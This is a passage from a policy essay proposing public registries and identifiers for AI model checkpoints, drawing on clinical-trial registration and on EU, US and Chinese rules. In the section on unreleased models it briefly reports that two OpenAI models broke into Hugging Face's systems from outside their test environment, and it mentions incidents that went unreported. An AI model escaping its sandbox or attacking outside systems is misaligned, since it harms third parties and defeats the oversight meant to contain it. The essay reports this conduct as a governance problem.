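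AI developers do not send each other customers in this way. If Example AI, the fictional developer of Kestrel 2, registered its checkpoints, researchers would cite the right one, and the company could show that a harmful answer came from a copy that someone else had compressed. But it could get most of these benefits by keeping good records on its own website.

The registry would also make the company's failures easier to find. For example, it would link Example AI's corrected refusal figures to every model that relied on the original system card. A lawyer for the user in the cleaning-product incident could use those records to establish what the developer knew and when. A competitor that stayed out of the registry would have no such records there, even if its models were worse. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to register. Requiring all of them to register would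 remove that reason.

### What happened when journals required trial registration

Drug companies once had a similar reason to avoid registration, because they could publish the trials that favoured their drugs and keep quiet about the rest. Doctors had no list of all the trials. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but the law behind it covered only trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, and many companies ignored it.

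In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials that began on or after 1 July 2005 had to be on a public register before the first patient enrolled, and earlier trials had until 13 September to register.

The policy had an immediate effect. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the number of registered trials rose by 73% over that period, from 13,153 to 22,714, and that new registrations went from about 30 a week to about 220. The records also improved, with the share of industry entries for treatment trials that lacked a specific name for the treatment falling from 10% to 2%. The policy worked because the leading journals acted together,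 and researchers and companies needed them to reach doctors.

Reporting the results of trials went much less well. A 2007 law extended compulsory registration to most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase, and required many sponsors to post results within a year of collecting the main data. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered and found that sponsors had reported results within a year for 13.4% of them. After a 2017 rule clarified the duty, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of 4,209 trials, and at all for 63.8%. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA had not imposed any by then, and it did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until 2021.

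A journal could refuse an unregistered clinical trial immediately, but a sponsor that withheld results faced only a fine that nobody collected. A developer might likewise accept an identifier quickly and leave the safety fields empty for years. A model registry therefore needs a penalty for missing test results that is as quick and certain as a journal's rejection.

Registering clinical trials made omissions easier to detect. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared the outcomes reported for 67 trials in five leading journals with those the researchers had specified in advance. Only nine trials had reported everything correctly. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, which nobody could have shown without a dated plan. A developer could similarly register its list of safety tests before running them, so that readers of the system card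 could see if one was missing.

### Proposals for a compulsory registry

Three related proposals would make registration a legal duty. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes that each country register models with capabilities at or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers would tell the government about a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

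McKernon and colleagues, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, developed this into a detailed design in 2024. Hadfield restates the case in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), forthcoming in *PNAS*. Since she worked on all three, their agreement is not independent support for the idea.

Hadfield argues that governments cannot regulate what they do not know about. The United States requires registration of cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, but has no registration regime specifically for AI. Under the proposal, developers would disclose what tests they had run and what risks they knew of, but would not have to run any particular test or meet a safety standard. The registration threshold would be set at the limit of the government's knowledge and would move as the technology advanced.

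Customers would do much of the enforcement. Businesses that use AI would face a penalty if they failed to check that a model was registered, just as employers in many countries have to check that a new employee may legally work there and banks have to check who their clients are. Foreign developers would then have to register to sell to those businesses. Hadfield calls registration an "off-switch" because the government could suspend it and customers would have to stop using the model. Their software might need to check the model's registration status at every request.

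McKernon and colleagues also propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover and giving customers six to twelve months to prepare for their own duty. They propose a public search page that lists each registered model with a unique identifier, and a digital certificate that developers could display, like the padlock that browsers show for secure websites.

This would be a much stronger incentive than anything in the DOI system, since an unregistered developer could lose its business customers at once. But a customer who checked the identifier would learn only that the developer had registered a model under that name. McKernon and colleagues' grouping of models into families would also make the off-switch less precise, because a regulator that wanted to suspend the compressed copy of checkpoint B might have to suspend all of Kestrel 2.

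These proposals also serve a different purpose from a DOI registry. Nearly all the information would go to the government in confidence, and the public could learn little more than whether a model was registered. Hadfield and colleagues presented this confidentiality as an advantage over the draft EU law of 2023, which would have put details of such models in a public database. A researcher could confirm that checkpoint B was registered but could not read its system card in the registry. The government could still use a DOI as the model's public identifier, and the DOI record could link to any safety documents the developer had published.

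### What the EU requires

The AI Act may require developers to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk before they train it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, developers should estimate the total computation before a large training run and notify the Commission if it will reach the threshold. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model before its final weights exist. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides under Article 52 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

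As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published its required list of models with systemic risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. If the Commission recalled a version, customers who knew only the product name might not be able to tell whether they were using it.

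The European Commission now has strong powers over developers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists access to models for evaluation and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. These channels would work better if models had public identifiers, because someone who reports "Kestrel 2" may mean any of five sets of weights.

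The requirement that every provider of a general-purpose model publish a summary of its training data shows how a disclosure law works when models lack agreed names. Before enforcement began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three major companies for releasing new models without meaningful summaries, although all three had signed the EU's code of practice. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had been more hesitant than some smaller ones to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

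Compliance had improved by the time the Commission could impose fines, but not by enough. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a Dublin research group called the AI Accountability Lab, reports that about two thirds of the expected summaries were available that month. Most got a C for transparency. Several were hard to find, and the researchers came across some only by accident.

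AIAL often could not tell which models a summary covered. Google had published one document for a broad family of models, despite significant differences in how it had trained them. Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for members of a family, which revealed differences that a shared summary would have hidden. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be legal if Sol derives from Luna and does not differ enough to count as a separate model, but AIAL could not tell. A registry with a "derived from" field would have shown whether Sol derives from Luna, though not whether it differs enough to count as a separate model.

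The AI Act creates a public database for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not for general-purpose models. A provider must enter the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it, but does not have to name the model inside it. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the amending regulation with the original text.

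### What American states and the federal government require

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, developers publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, and no state office assigns numbers to the models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

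New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and the amended version is close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and large developers will have to file a statement with that office identifying the company and its owners. New York will therefore have something close to a register of frontier developers, but not of their models.

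Federal policy could undo both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. The order could not repeal a state law. Overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. If either happened, developers could stop filing the reports that a registry might link to. The registry's contracts should therefore require those reports without reference to state law.

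The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In 2026 it agreed with developers on a framework for reviewing frontier models, but according to press reports, the text is unpublished and open-weight models are exempt. If so, the public cannot check what a review covers, and the framework leaves out the models whose hashes outsiders can verify.

On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the president. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments concern the companies' procedures and do not create public identifiers, but the standards could require auditors to name the exact checkpoints they examined.

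### China's filing numbers

China comes closest to giving AI models public identifiers by law. Before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion, a company submits its documents to its provincial cyberspace office. That office reviews them and passes them to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which completes the filing. If an app only calls another company's filed model, its maker registers with the provincial office instead.

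The authorities publish lists of the services and their filing numbers. Baidu's chatbot, for example, is numbered `Beijing-WenXinYiYan-20230821`, which combines a place, the service's Chinese name and a date. Apps have to display the name and number of the filed model they use, so a customer can trace an app to the model's supplier. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing and another 105 had registered locally.

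However, the number is more like a product name than a checkpoint identifier, because it identifies a service and does not show which weights the company ran on a given day. It also does not lead to a public safety record. The authorities do look at safety, and Hadfield cites a draft Chinese standard under which a model has to answer a set percentage of test questions "correctly", but the public list does not include the answers. China's example still shows that a government can make hundreds of companies register and display a number.

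| Rule | Who receives the information | Public identifier for a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification and list | European Commission | No number; a name, once the list appears |
| EU database (rules postponed) | European Commission, national authorities and mostly the public | For high-risk systems, not for the models inside them |
| California's SB 53 | The public, and the Office of Emergency Services | No |
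| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public, and the Department of Financial Services | No |
| US review framework and White House accord | Federal government and auditors | No |
| China's filings | Provincial and national cyberspace offices | Yes, but for a service |

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that special duties should apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, so that the law does not depend on identifying models at all. Only five to ten American firms build frontier models, and these firms change much more slowly than their products.

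Ball and Ramakrishnan object to legal thresholds based on training computation because they can miss capable models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count is also open to dispute. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, a developer could count the repeated work once or twice.

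They also point to risks that no single model's record would show. A company might fail to protect a secret algorithm from foreign spies. Or it might have one model that acts skilfully on its own and a much weaker one that knows how to make biological weapons, and the danger would come from using the two together.

Their objection to identifying each new model is the most relevant to a registry. Developers build models by fine-tuning and combining older ones, and it makes little sense to demand a major disclosure after every minor change. Under the proposed approach, the law would not need to distinguish one model from another. A company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its systems, and between those reports whenever it made a decision that could cause severe harm.

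This is a good argument against using an identifier to decide when a company's legal duties begin, but a company that reports a dangerous capability still has to name the system that has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own proposal for model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, also requires names. Each public model would need an up-to-date spec, but developers could draw the boundaries between their models as they liked. The confusion over GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol shows what can happen when developers do that and outsiders cannot see where the boundaries are.

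Outside tests have the same problem. Hadfield notes that someone testing a closed model through an API may not know whether the developer has since modified it, or which model handled a particular prompt. Regulating the company does not make such a test easier to interpret.

The two approaches fit together well. A law could oblige every developer above a spending threshold to join the registry, and the registry could require an identifier for each set of released weights, whether or not it differed significantly from the last. The spending threshold would also solve the problem of compiling a membership list, because a government can establish a developer's spending more easily than its training computation. It would still miss a small company with a dangerous model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but an open registry could at least let such a company join voluntarily.

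### Models that the public has never used

Gao Ya (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A registry that covered only public releases would have had no record for a model still in testing, even after it caused harm.

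EU law may have a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that this makes it unclear whether developers must test a model and document its risks if they never intend to sell it. The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle helps close this gap if the developer later releases the model, but helps much less if it doesn't. Zhang notes that a law in Illinois explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment.

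Incident reporting also depends on definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, that OpenAI did not report to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers.

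The 2024 registry proposal by McKernon and colleagues would not close the gap, because it requires registration only before public deployment. It would be better to require registration when anyone outside the training team first relies on a checkpoint. That includes employees who use it for real work and outside testers whose results the developer intends to publish, as with OpenAI's o3-preview. The developer would also have to register any checkpoint involved in a serious incident, even one it had planned to delete the next day.

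American rules for medical devices suggest how developers could register models before release without revealing their plans. The sponsor of a device trial registers it on time, but the government normally withholds the record from the public until a regulator approves or clears the device. A developer could likewise register an unreleased checkpoint with a hash and a date that only regulators could see. If it released the model, the record would become public with its original date. If the model caused an incident before release, regulators could publish the record without the developer's consent.

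### Trade secrets and rival registries

Developers could object that even a short public record helps competitors. An opaque identifier and a hash reveal nothing about a model's size or design, but dates and links between related models reveal more. Frequent new checkpoints might show that a company had sped up its training, and a "derived from" link might show that a popular cheap model was a copy of an expensive one. Developers already publish many of these facts at launch, so delaying the record until release would address most of this objection.

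Under a useful rule in California's law, a developer may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger public safety or cybersecurity from its documents, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then know that something is missing, and the state can ask for it later. If the whole registry were confidential, an outside evaluator could not compare its own results with the developer's claims.

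Governments are unlikely to share one confidential database, whatever its rules. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose national registries with common standards, and suggest that one country could accept a registration made in another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a November report that Singapore is considering a national registry for AI agents and exploring whether it could adapt the internet's domain name system to track them.

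If China, the EU and the United States each assigned their own number to checkpoint B, it could have three official identifiers in addition to its product name and API IDs. Clinical trials already have this problem. The World Health Organization runs a search portal that combines records from national trial registers, but a trial run in several countries can still have several numbers. The WHO also offers a universal trial number to link these records, but it works only if sponsors obtain one and enter it in every register.

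AI models have an advantage here because a hash can show that two entries refer to the same weights. Each government could keep its own number and confidential file, and the DOI record could list all the numbers. A government that distrusted the others would have to disclose only that its file existed.

### Who could do what the journals did

Even without a new law, some organisations, such as those that run benchmarks, could refuse to deal with unregistered models. Developers like to announce high scores on launch day, so if ARC Prize and a few others listed only models with a checkpoint identifier, a developer that didn't spend the few minutes needed to register would lose publicity. But developers can publish their own scores, so this pressure would be weaker than that from the medical journals.

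Scientific journals and conferences could require authors to cite the checkpoint they used. Authors who used an alias such as `chat-latest` could not comply, so they would have a reason to press the developer for an identifier or switch to a model that had one. The requirement would have little effect on sales, but it would create the habit of citation that made DOIs valuable to publishers.

Large customers have more power to make developers register. A government could buy only registered models, or require its contractors to use them, without a law covering everyone else. Cloud companies already assign their own IDs to other developers' models, and could require a registry identifier before selling them. But Google and Amazon also build models, so they might hesitate to enforce a rule that exposed their own safety records.

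Governments could also give developers a reason to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that in many countries registering land gives the owner a secure legal title. Owners therefore want to register. An AI registry could offer developers a more modest benefit, such as a single filing that California, New York and the EU would all accept. A company that now prepares separate documents for each would save work, and the authorities could refuse a combined filing that did not name the checkpoint the testers had run.
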